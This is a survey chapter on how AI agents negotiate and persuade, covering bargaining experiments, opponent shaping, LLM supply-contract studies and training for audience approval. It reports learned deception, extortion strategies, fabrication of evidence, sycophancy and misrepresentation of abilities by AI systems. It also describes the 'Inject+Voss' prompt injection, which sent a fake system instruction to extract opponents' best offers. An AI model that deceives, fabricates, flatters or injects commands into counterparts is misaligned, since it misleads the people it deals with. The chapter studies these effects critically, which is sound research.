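The strategies described so far were worked out in advance. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) tested whether a program would learn to bargain hard by itself. They collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

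The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They then tried two ways to make it score more points. The first was reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The second was planning, in which the program drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

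| Version | Deals reached with the imitation model | Deals reached with people | Points per deal with people | Points per negotiation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Planning | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Both | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

With both methods, the program scored far more per completed deal than the imitation model did, but no more per negotiation, because so many talks failed. Its human partners also did worse, averaging 4.2 points against it and 5.8 against the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues stress that the program outscored the people it negotiated with, which is true, but it would have scored just as much by bargaining less hard.

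They trace the failures mainly to the training partner. The imitation model usually gave in when the program repeated the same demand, whereas people often walked away with nothing rather than yield. The Pong agent that learned to beat one built-in opponent and lost to all others had a similar weakness. Some failures may have been misunderstandings, since a deal counted only if both sides recorded the same division.

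Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which the program showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave it up as a concession. In one conversation, where only the hats were worth points to it, the program first demanded everything except the ball, then offered to settle for the hats, and got all 10 of its points. It made no false statement, but its demand was misleading about which items were worth points to it. The researchers call this learned deception, although they do not count how often it happened. Nobody instructed the program to mislead; such messages led to higher scores in the simulated conversations. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were tiny compared with the language models that negotiate today.

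### Learning to exploit another learner

The imitation model stayed fixed while the program trained against it. If both sides keep learning, one can gain by influencing what the other learns, a strategy researchers call opponent shaping. The easiest agent to shape is a naive learner, which adjusts its policy to raise its own reward and treats the other player as unchanging.

Naive learners trained together in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting. In LOLA, an early shaping method from 2018, an agent calculates how its own behaviour will change its opponent's next update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat on their own.

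*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to long-term influence with a method named M-FOS, which treats a whole repeated game as one move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own next policy. Training rewards M-FOS for its total payoff over 100 such updates. In the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

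| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner, naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| M-FOS, naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative. It then switched between extortion and plain defection, so that the learner kept adjusting to a policy that had already changed. The learner scored less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. Against an opponent that always found the best response to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS came close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson and scored −0.71.

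The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better one for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, close to the scores from ordinary cooperation.

Shaping was destructive in a version of Chicken where each player loses 100 in a collision and the winner gains only 1. LOLA agents drove straight to force their opponents to swerve. This earned 0.94 against naive learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each. Like two committed bargainers, each had a strategy that depended on the other yielding. Two M-FOS agents avoided the crash and averaged −0.01. They had trained first with naive learners, which were gradually replaced by other M-FOS agents. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because the outcome otherwise depends heavily on where training starts.

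### When both sides shape each other

Newer work suggests that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation if both sides keep adapting. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent was a sequence model, a network that predicts what comes next from everything so far. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, and it had to infer which kind of opponent it faced from that opponent's moves.

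Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

- An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that adaptable agent learned to extort it, because an agent that looks for its best response will give in to an extortioner.
- Two agents that had both learned extortion then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, later training reinforced the change, and both became cooperative.

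Press and Dyson's extortioners get stuck in mutual defection because their strategies are fixed. An agent that adapts can escape, since giving in to an extortioner gives it a higher payoff than fighting back. When both agents give in and both demand cooperation, neither keeps its advantage.

This outcome depended on how the agents trained. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent who its opponent was, the agents ended up defecting against each other. In both cases they did not need to learn to adapt during a game. The main result held for two learning algorithms and across ten runs. But the agents were small networks playing one two-player game, and the researchers did not test the suggestion that the same process would make large language models cooperate.

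*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a single shaping agent led its partner to cooperate in every run of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it did best when both agents cooperated.

Agents that can choose their partners have another defence against exploitation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), learning agents chose their partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that mostly cooperated attracted partners, and those that mainly exploited others did not. Cooperation became common only after most of the cooperative agents had also learned to retaliate. A hard bargainer in such a market loses future deals as well as the present one, but that penalty disappears if its partners have no one else to deal with.

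## Language-model negotiators in experiments and in use

Agents built on today's language models can negotiate without practice games, unlike Facebook's 2017 program. When the prompt only describes the payoffs, two such agents usually reach a deal. Pairs differ more in how they split the surplus and whether the contract makes sense for both sides.

### A supply contract with a known solution

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a bargaining problem that game theorists had already solved. A buyer and a seller must agree on an order quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. They alternate offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they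 fail to agree. The prompts include the payoffs, both sides' discount factors and an instruction to reject any contract that would lose the agent money, but no instructions on how to bargain.

When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. It brings in about 4,560 on average (less than 80 × 60, because demand sometimes falls short) and costs 2,400 to make, which leaves a surplus of about 2,160 to divide.

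In the main part of the study, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times, making 2,160 negotiations in all. Liang and Xu varied the buyer's demand, the side that made the first offer and the two discount factors. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, and their contracts produced 95.4% of the best possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while fully rational players would have taken 1.25. With the discount factors in the prompts, this delay and the weaker contracts left 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% for rational players. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test because a round between two programs takes only seconds.

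### Model, developer and prompt

A model's strength mainly affected the quality of the contract. Developers' strongest models produced 98.9% of the best possible surplus on average, and their weakest produced 91.0%. Strength had much less effect on how the two sides split the surplus, which differed more between developers. The table shows the buyer's share when both sides used the same model.

| Developer | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model |
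|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

A buyer's share of 91% could come from a tough buyer or a soft seller. To find out which, Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies and had each model play both buyer and seller. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal.

| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
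|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max did worse than Gemini-3-Pro, so most of the 91% came from concessions by the Qwen3-Max seller. Model strength did predict how two OpenAI models split the surplus. GPT-5.2 kept 65% when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which kept only 48% when selling to GPT-5.2.

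The discount factors in the prompt affected the split more than either of these. Buyers got 71% on average when the prompts made them much more patient than the seller (0.9 against 0.4) and 40% in the reverse case. Bargaining theory predicts a shift in the same direction but a larger one, with buyers getting 91% and 13%. All nine models produced splits closer to even than the theory predicts.

In Liang and Xu's study, patience, model strength, the buyer's demand and the order of offers together explain only about 15% of the variation in the split. They report that patience accounts for 90% of this explained variation, or about 14% of the total.

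An agent's patience is set by a discount factor in its prompt, so a company can enter a false one. With a real factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when their prompts gave 0.9. But with a real factor of 0.9, five of the nine earned more as buyers when their prompts gave a lower factor, which means less patience. Each agent in this experiment also had access to the other's stated factor, which a real counterpart usually wouldn't have.

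The difference between developers remained when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, so persuasive writing explains little of it. Messages did affect some models' results. For example, when two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated without messages, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%. All of these models now have successors, and Liang and Xu expect the rankings to change as companies update their models.

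### What a high deal rate hides

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, put 13 agents through the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated opponent. They set the opponent's reservation value, urgency and manner, so they could trace a poor result to the agent. In some negotiations no price could suit both sides, so agreeing to a deal was a mistake. In the others, the researchers scored each agent by its average share of the surplus, counting a failed negotiation as zero. Leading models closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they got, how well they read the opponent and whether they kept to the rules.

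They also propose a way to tell whether an agent does poorly because it lacks information or because it bargains badly. The agent negotiates first with only its own guesses about the opponent, then with the correct probabilities, and finally with the full truth. If it still falls short of the best possible strategy when it knows the full truth, the problem is how it bargains.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in simulated car sales. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model negotiated over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some conditions, the prompt gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted. In the table, a score of 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

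| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is well outside what chance would produce with 100 negotiations per condition. The seller's loss of 0.044 could be chance. The informed agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly. But the sellers used it mostly to please the buyer, giving up their preferred car model or interior without getting a higher price in return.

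The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much price mattered to either side. A high opening demand may therefore work on such an agent even if nothing backs it up. Cosentino and colleagues also required both agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the requirement raised the share of talks that failed from 13% to 20% and did not make the contracts more efficient.

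### Agents told to be tough

Some people who write prompts to win ask for aggression outright. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents played over 180,000 negotiations, and in the final round each agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. A prompt could ask for both warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests), and a language model scored every prompt from 0 to 100 on each.

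Counting failed negotiations, warmer agents earned more points in the rental and job talks and claimed more value in the price talks. More dominant agents also claimed more value in the price talks. Among completed deals, dominant agents again did better, but warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Warmth therefore helped by preventing failed talks, not by securing better terms. Facebook's program, by contrast, had secured better terms but had more failed talks.

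It is less certain that dominance itself prevents deals. Vaccaro and colleagues describe dominant agents as prone to impasse and link these agents' longer conversations to failed talks, but they also write that dominance had a significant effect only on value claimed. The researchers did not assign warmth or dominance at random, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways too.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents regularly walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value". This agent reached deals, did well for itself and left its opponents satisfied. An agent can thus pursue selfish aims in a friendly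 manner, which a measure of tone would miss.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, placing commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their best and final one, and assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me". It then pushed back on any offer worse than the best one listed. This is misrepresentation more than hard bargaining, and it works because a language model can mistake an opponent's message for an order. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

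An agent could also claim a lot of value without threats or tricks. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to work through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation, and to keep that reasoning hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

### Hard bargaining without instructions

Liang and Xu did not tell their agents to be tough, but some bargained hard. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 got better terms as a seller by holding out. Its talks with a GPT-5-mini buyer lasted 2.46 rounds and earned it 931 on average, compared with 2.03 rounds and 680 when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2.

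Some buyers also concealed their demand. A buyer who expects to sell 80 units gains if the seller believes it will sell only 40, because the seller then expects a smaller payment. A language model labelled the agents' reasoning, and it marked this pretence in an average of 13.8% of a high-demand buyer's turns and 1.3% of a low-demand buyer's. The agents therefore misled mostly when they could gain by it. Their response to incentives was still crude, since impatient buyers, who in theory should pretend most often, did so least.

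Hard bargaining carried almost no risk in these negotiations because the other side nearly always agreed to a deal. The same opening demand could be much riskier against opponents like those who walked away from "The Art of the Deal".

Language models may bargain less aggressively than their incentives warrant. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models, and Bayesian agents, which are programs built for the game that revise their estimates as evidence comes in. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. The language models made more conservative proposals and earned about as much as people did. Frequent rejection probably does little harm when a player can soon try again, but it would be far more harmful in a single negotiation over one contract.

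### Errors that look like toughness

Long talks and lopsided contracts can result from weak negotiating as well as tough negotiating. In Liang and Xu's study, GPT-4o-mini took 3.40 rounds on average, while GPT-5.2 took 2.68. Yet in 36% of the deals between copies of GPT-4o-mini, at least one side signed a contract that lost it money.

Suppose a high-demand buyer calculates its revenue as 80 × 60 = 4,800 and agrees to pay 4,700. Its average revenue is actually about 4,560, so it loses 140, while the seller earns 2,300, which is more than the whole surplus. The buyer lost money because it miscalculated, but someone who saw only the terms might think the seller had bargained ruthlessly. The buyer overpaid in 109 of the 138 losing contracts, and the seller accepted less than its costs in the other 29.

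These errors occurred in 19.2% of deals between the companies' weakest models, 0.6% of deals between their mid-range models and none between their strongest. Nearly all came from the two models that answer without first working through the problem in writing. These were also the two oldest models in the test, so their age may be part of the reason.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studied similar risks for consumers by having a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle over real products. Cosentino and colleagues report that it found large gaps between models, and that some agents broke their budgets or agreed to unreasonable deals. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) suggests that people may therefore need the best agent to represent them. Which agent is best may depend on the role, since Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max was a capable buyer but a poor seller.

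Scoring software can record a negotiation as failed when the agents reached a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two small Llama models as part of a plan to add bargaining rules to A2A, a standard for messages between agents. A2A and MCP, a related standard that connects agents to tools, specify how messages are sent but don't check whether the terms make sense. In one set of 30 free-form negotiations, the scoring software recorded three failures. The researchers read the transcripts and found that two of these were agreements, so the true success rate was about 97%, not 90%. Studies that infer toughness from failed talks also need to check whether the talks really failed.

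The agents' weakness was almost the opposite of greed. They had to divide two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods. If each took all of its preferred good, their joint value would be 400, while splitting both goods equally would give 300. In free-form talks, agreements reached about 75% of the maximum with either model, roughly what equal splits would produce. A fixed format for offers raised this to 84% for the larger model but made almost no difference for the smaller one.

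Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. The larger model always bid its true value of 90. The smaller one did so in only one of 30 trials, and its bids were between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao take this as evidence that the auction's guarantee of honest bidding can fail with some models, but I think it is better evidence of imprecision. The next bidder valued the item at 65, so if that bidder was roughly honest, the smaller model would have won at the same price with any bid in that range.

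### Evidence from real transactions

Some companies already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, according to MIT Sloan. Liang and Xu write that Walmart uses agents from the software company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, more than its staff could negotiate with one by one. Neither source gives figures for prices, savings or failed talks, and Liang and Xu cite Pactum's own product page for the Walmart case. Independent measurements of how such agents treat suppliers seem to be lacking, so there is little basis for saying whether they bargain harder than human buyers.

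In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic had agents running on its Claude models trade personal belongings for its employees, with no person involved in the bargaining. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones, which matches what they found between two OpenAI models of different strength. Project Deal could not test their finding that strength is a poor guide across companies, because every agent was a Claude model. Better prices alone don't show that the stronger agents were aggressive, and the evidence comes from the company that makes the models.

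Tricks from the competition could also reach commercial systems. The creator of "Inject+Voss" reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, though this does not show the company uses prompt injection.

Commercial systems also differ from the agents in these experiments. According to Liang and Xu, products such as Pactum give their agents permitted ranges and fallback rules, which the researchers deliberately left out. A hard limit on price would prevent many of the contracts that weaker models signed at a loss. It could also commit an agent to a tougher position than its designers intended, and two such agents may miss a deal that would have suited both companies.

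## Language models competing for an audience or a buyer's agent

In much of commerce and politics, several sellers, candidates or platforms address the same audience at once, and the audience picks one of them. The audience may be people or user agents that choose for them. A negotiator, by contrast, faces one counterpart, who can ask questions and refuse a bad offer. Competitors for an audience are tempted to exaggerate because the audience usually chooses before anyone can check their claims. Researchers have studied whether training a language model on an audience's choices makes it less honest, and whether platforms that exaggerate win when they pitch to a user agent.

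### Training a model on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to be persuasive while staying true to the source. The model wrote two versions for each source text, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people who each chose one. Each person had a short biography, and some biographies were based on film characters such as Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

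El and Zou then trained the model to produce the version that the majority had chosen. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions. After training, it competed against the original model on 1,024 new source texts per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

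| Content flagged | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |
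| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain" and warn of a race to the bottom. In most rows, the relative changes make the effect look larger than it was. Even with a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation, only about 49 of 1,024 posts contained it after training, compared with 17 before. Llama's disinformation rate fell by 2.25 percentage points, but it had started at more than four times Qwen's rate and was still 0.74 points higher than Qwen's after training.

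The paper's abstract makes the link between competitive gains and deception look closer than the results show. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model, Qwen with text feedback, which was chosen over the original Qwen 57.5% of the time.

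Success and dishonesty did not always rise together either. After the same training, Llama's posts won 52.4% of choices while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of choices after training on the preferred versions alone, yet the share containing misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches to 15. El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's check three times, which measures how consistent the checker is, but not how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

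The checks are also narrow. They count as "disinformation" any figure missing from the source text, such as a death toll of 80 in a post about a bombing that had killed at least 78 people. GPT-4o would therefore pass a false statement without numbers and flag a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere.

The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

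### What the test with people shows

El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches by the original Llama model and the version trained with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks each judged about half of the 49 pairs. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate among simulated customers.

Training on simulated customers can therefore produce pitches that people prefer. The reported probability of getting such a result by chance, about 1 in 6,400, is too low because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about two dozen of them. The participants also spent no money and only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

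The test doesn't show that people reward misrepresentation. GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. If the pitches in the test were typical, and people had chosen every misleading one, misrepresentation would have added about 1.3 percentage points to the model's share. The actual gain was 6.2 points, so most of it must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. On this evidence, misrepresentation looks more like a by-product of training the model to please an audience than the main source of its gain.

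### Rivalry or approval?

El and Zou blame competition, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of training for approval in general. The same model wrote both versions of each message, and the simulated audience's choice only showed which one it preferred. No rival adapted to what the model had learned. As a simple control, they could have shown each simulated customer one pitch at a time, asked how likely the customer was to buy, and trained the model on those ratings.

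Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, because their model had an audience but no rival. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade the juror, using a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

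After 100 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter model could raise a juror's probability of conviction by 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training, when the juror started at 10%. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for. This kind of dishonesty can therefore increase without rivalry. The increase was much larger than in El and Zou's experiment, though the tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

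Rivalry might still lead a model to use more false information by making its audience harder to persuade. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on a juror with no initial leaning, it ended up using false information in 73% of trials. With the stubborn juror, it did so in nearly all trials. A customer who already has a good offer from a competitor may resemble the stubborn juror, but the experiment did not test this.

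Some of the fabrication was not deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether they were true. The more training a model had received, the more of these claims it accepted. The harm to the listener is the same whether or not the fabrication is deliberate. Teaching a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies with a penalty for unacceptable ones worked best.

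In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o to a very large audience. The model flattered users, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward for user approval, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Tests with a small number of users had looked favourable.

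*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains how such flattery can arise. People who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. A reward model that learns to predict these ratings gives agreement a high score whether or not the answer is correct, and training then makes the language model agree more often. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the signal that OpenAI described involves no contest with a rival. Competition may lead companies to seek users' approval, but the account offers no evidence on this.

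In other settings, rivals clearly lose. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

### Platforms that pitch to a user agent

A user agent could protect people from such messages by comparing offers more thoroughly than they would, but it could also reward exaggeration if it accepts the offers' claims without checking them. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, using simulated markets for musical instruments, video games and sports equipment built from Amazon reviews.

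A simulated user described a need. The user agent passed it to six platforms, and each returned one product with a short explanation. The agent ranked three of the offers, and the user bought one or none. One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played all the roles. Every request came from a real customer's history, and the target was a product that this customer had later bought and rated highly. Hong and colleagues counted how often the simulated user bought the target, although other products could also have been suitable.

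Each platform was assigned one of three styles. Strict platforms stressed evidence and limitations, balanced ones weighed benefits against drawbacks, and exaggerating ones wrote confident, selectively positive explanations that could play down a product's faults. None could invent objective features. The style did not affect which product a platform offered.

With two platforms of each style, the exaggerating platforms supplied a third of the offers but took 73–78% of the first places in the agent's ranking. When all six platforms exaggerated, users almost never left without buying, and total purchases were about 10 percentage points higher than when all six were strict, which a platform that measured only its sales would count as an improvement.

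Exaggeration mattered most when platforms sold the same products. When every platform carried the full range, the agent's first choice was usually a product that platforms of different styles had offered at the same time, and the agent chose the exaggerated version in 97.5% of these cases. When the platforms' ranges overlapped little, such cases were much rarer, and the agent chose the exaggerated version in 79.7% of them. Retailers that sell the same branded goods would therefore have the most to gain from exaggerating to this kind of agent.

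### Keeping records of past claims

Hong and colleagues then let each user's agent keep notes on the platforms. After a purchase, the simulated user wrote a review. The language model compared the review with the platform's original explanation and noted whether the claims had proved accurate, without information about the platform's style. The agent kept up to ten notes per platform and used them when ranking new offers.

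Exaggerating platforms' share of first places fell to 36–41%. Purchases of the target product rose by 5.8 percentage points on average, much less than the change in first places, because the user could buy from any position on the list.

The notes rate the accuracy of a platform's claims, not the buyer's satisfaction. In one case, a platform recommended a speaker but warned that it was made for bass and might sound different from a guitar speaker. The buyer disliked the sound and returned it, but the platform still received a high mark for reliability because its warning had been correct. Exaggerating platforms received high marks for 41.5% of purchases, strict ones for 76.1% and balanced ones for 86.3%. Most of the exaggerating platforms' other marks were "mixed", so the records made the agent more sceptical but did not lead it to exclude any platform.

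How well this works depends on which model does the ranking. Hong and colleagues repeated the sports equipment test with four models, which also played the user and kept the records.

| Model | Exaggerators' first places, no records | Exaggerators' first places, with records | Target bought, no records | Target bought, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.1% | 40.2% | 45.9% | 48.2% |
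| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.9% | 48.7% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.3% | 33.8% | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 22.0% | 48.5% | 50.3% |

A style with no advantage would take a third of the first places. With GLM-5.2, records pushed exaggerating platforms well below that share, so a platform would have a reason to stop exaggerating. With either DeepSeek model, exaggerating platforms stayed above a third, and exaggeration would still attract more attention than honesty. But the platforms' styles were fixed in this experiment, so they could not learn to exaggerate or respond to the records. The results show which behaviour the market rewards, but not what platforms would end up doing.

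The researchers also compared using the user agent with visiting one platform chosen at random. Users bought the target product 4.2 to 4.8 times as often with the agent. Much of this advantage follows from the design. Most products were on only one or two platforms, and the researchers set an 80% chance that a platform carrying the target would consider it. These settings alone give the target a 20% chance of appearing on a random platform and an 87% chance of appearing when the agent asks all six. Real shoppers often know which shop to try, so their gain would probably be smaller.

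When the market grew from 6 platforms to 24, users bought the target 13 percentage points less often, even with records, although it was more likely to be among the offers. The agent still showed only three products, and competing offers had grown faster than the chances to see the target.

### Why every platform may exaggerate

Zheng and colleagues let platforms choose how much to exaggerate, in a mathematical model and in simulations. Each item has a true value r between 0 and 1 for the user, and the platform reports

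claimed value = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is its degree of exaggeration. At λ = 0 the claim is honest, and at λ = 1 every item appears perfect. The user agent usually picks the offer with the highest score, but with some randomness, which the model expresses as ν. A platform's payoff is the true value of the items that users take from it, so it gains from being chosen and has no direct cost of exaggerating.

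Suppose a user's original platform offers an item worth 0.6, and two others offer items worth 0.9 and 0.1. If all three platforms state these values honestly and ν = 0.1, the agent nearly always picks the best item, and the user gets 0.89 on average. If all three claim the maximum, the agent has to choose at random, and the user gets 0.53 on average, less than the 0.6 from the original platform alone.

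No platform can gain by being the only honest one. If the platform with the best item claimed its true value of 0.9 while the others claimed 1, its chance of selection would fall from 33% to 16%. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that, when the agent keeps no records, it is a weak equilibrium for every platform to claim the maximum value. If the others do so, a platform might do equally well with another strategy, but never better. They do not show that platforms would learn to behave this way, or that this is the only equilibrium.

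Records change the outcome even if no platform becomes more honest. In this model, the agent learns an item's true value only after the user has consumed it, then subtracts the platform's past overstatement from that platform's next claim. In the example, the agent would learn to subtract 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 from the three claims, which are all still at the maximum of 1. This recovers the true values, so the user gets 0.89 again.

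### How many purchases the agent needs

Learning these corrections costs the user some bad choices, and every additional platform is one more that the agent has to find out about. Let G be a minimum for the average gain that the user would make by leaving the original platform if all claims were accurate. Let δ be the most that a platform's overstatement to this user can vary over time. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user's actual gain per interaction, after T interactions with n platforms, is at least

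G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν)

Here Ψ limits the total loss from learning about one platform. It depends on ν and on η, the weight the agent gives to its latest experience. At η = 1 the agent relies only on that experience, and Ψ = 1 − e^(−1/ν). The last term is a continuing loss that occurs when the amount of overstatement changes after the agent has measured it.

The user is certain to do at least as well on average as on the original platform once the expression reaches zero, which gives

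T = nΨ/(G − δ/(2ν))

With ν = 0.5, Ψ is 0.865, so the user can lose at most 8.65 in total across ten platforms. A gain of G = 0.2 per interaction makes up for that loss after 44 interactions. The table shows how the number changes.

| Platforms n | Variation in overstatement δ | Sufficient number of interactions T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 87 |
| 20 | 0 | 87 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 173 |
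| 10 | 0.2 | no guarantee |

An agent can correct for a platform that always exaggerates by the same amount, so the lasting harm is small. Varying exaggeration is harder to correct for, and at δ = 0.2 the continuing loss could cancel the entire gain. A more decisive agent is more vulnerable to this variation. At ν = 0.1, the loss could reach 0.5 per interaction with δ = 0.1. Platforms have no obligation to keep δ small, and one that understood the system could exaggerate most on its most important sales.

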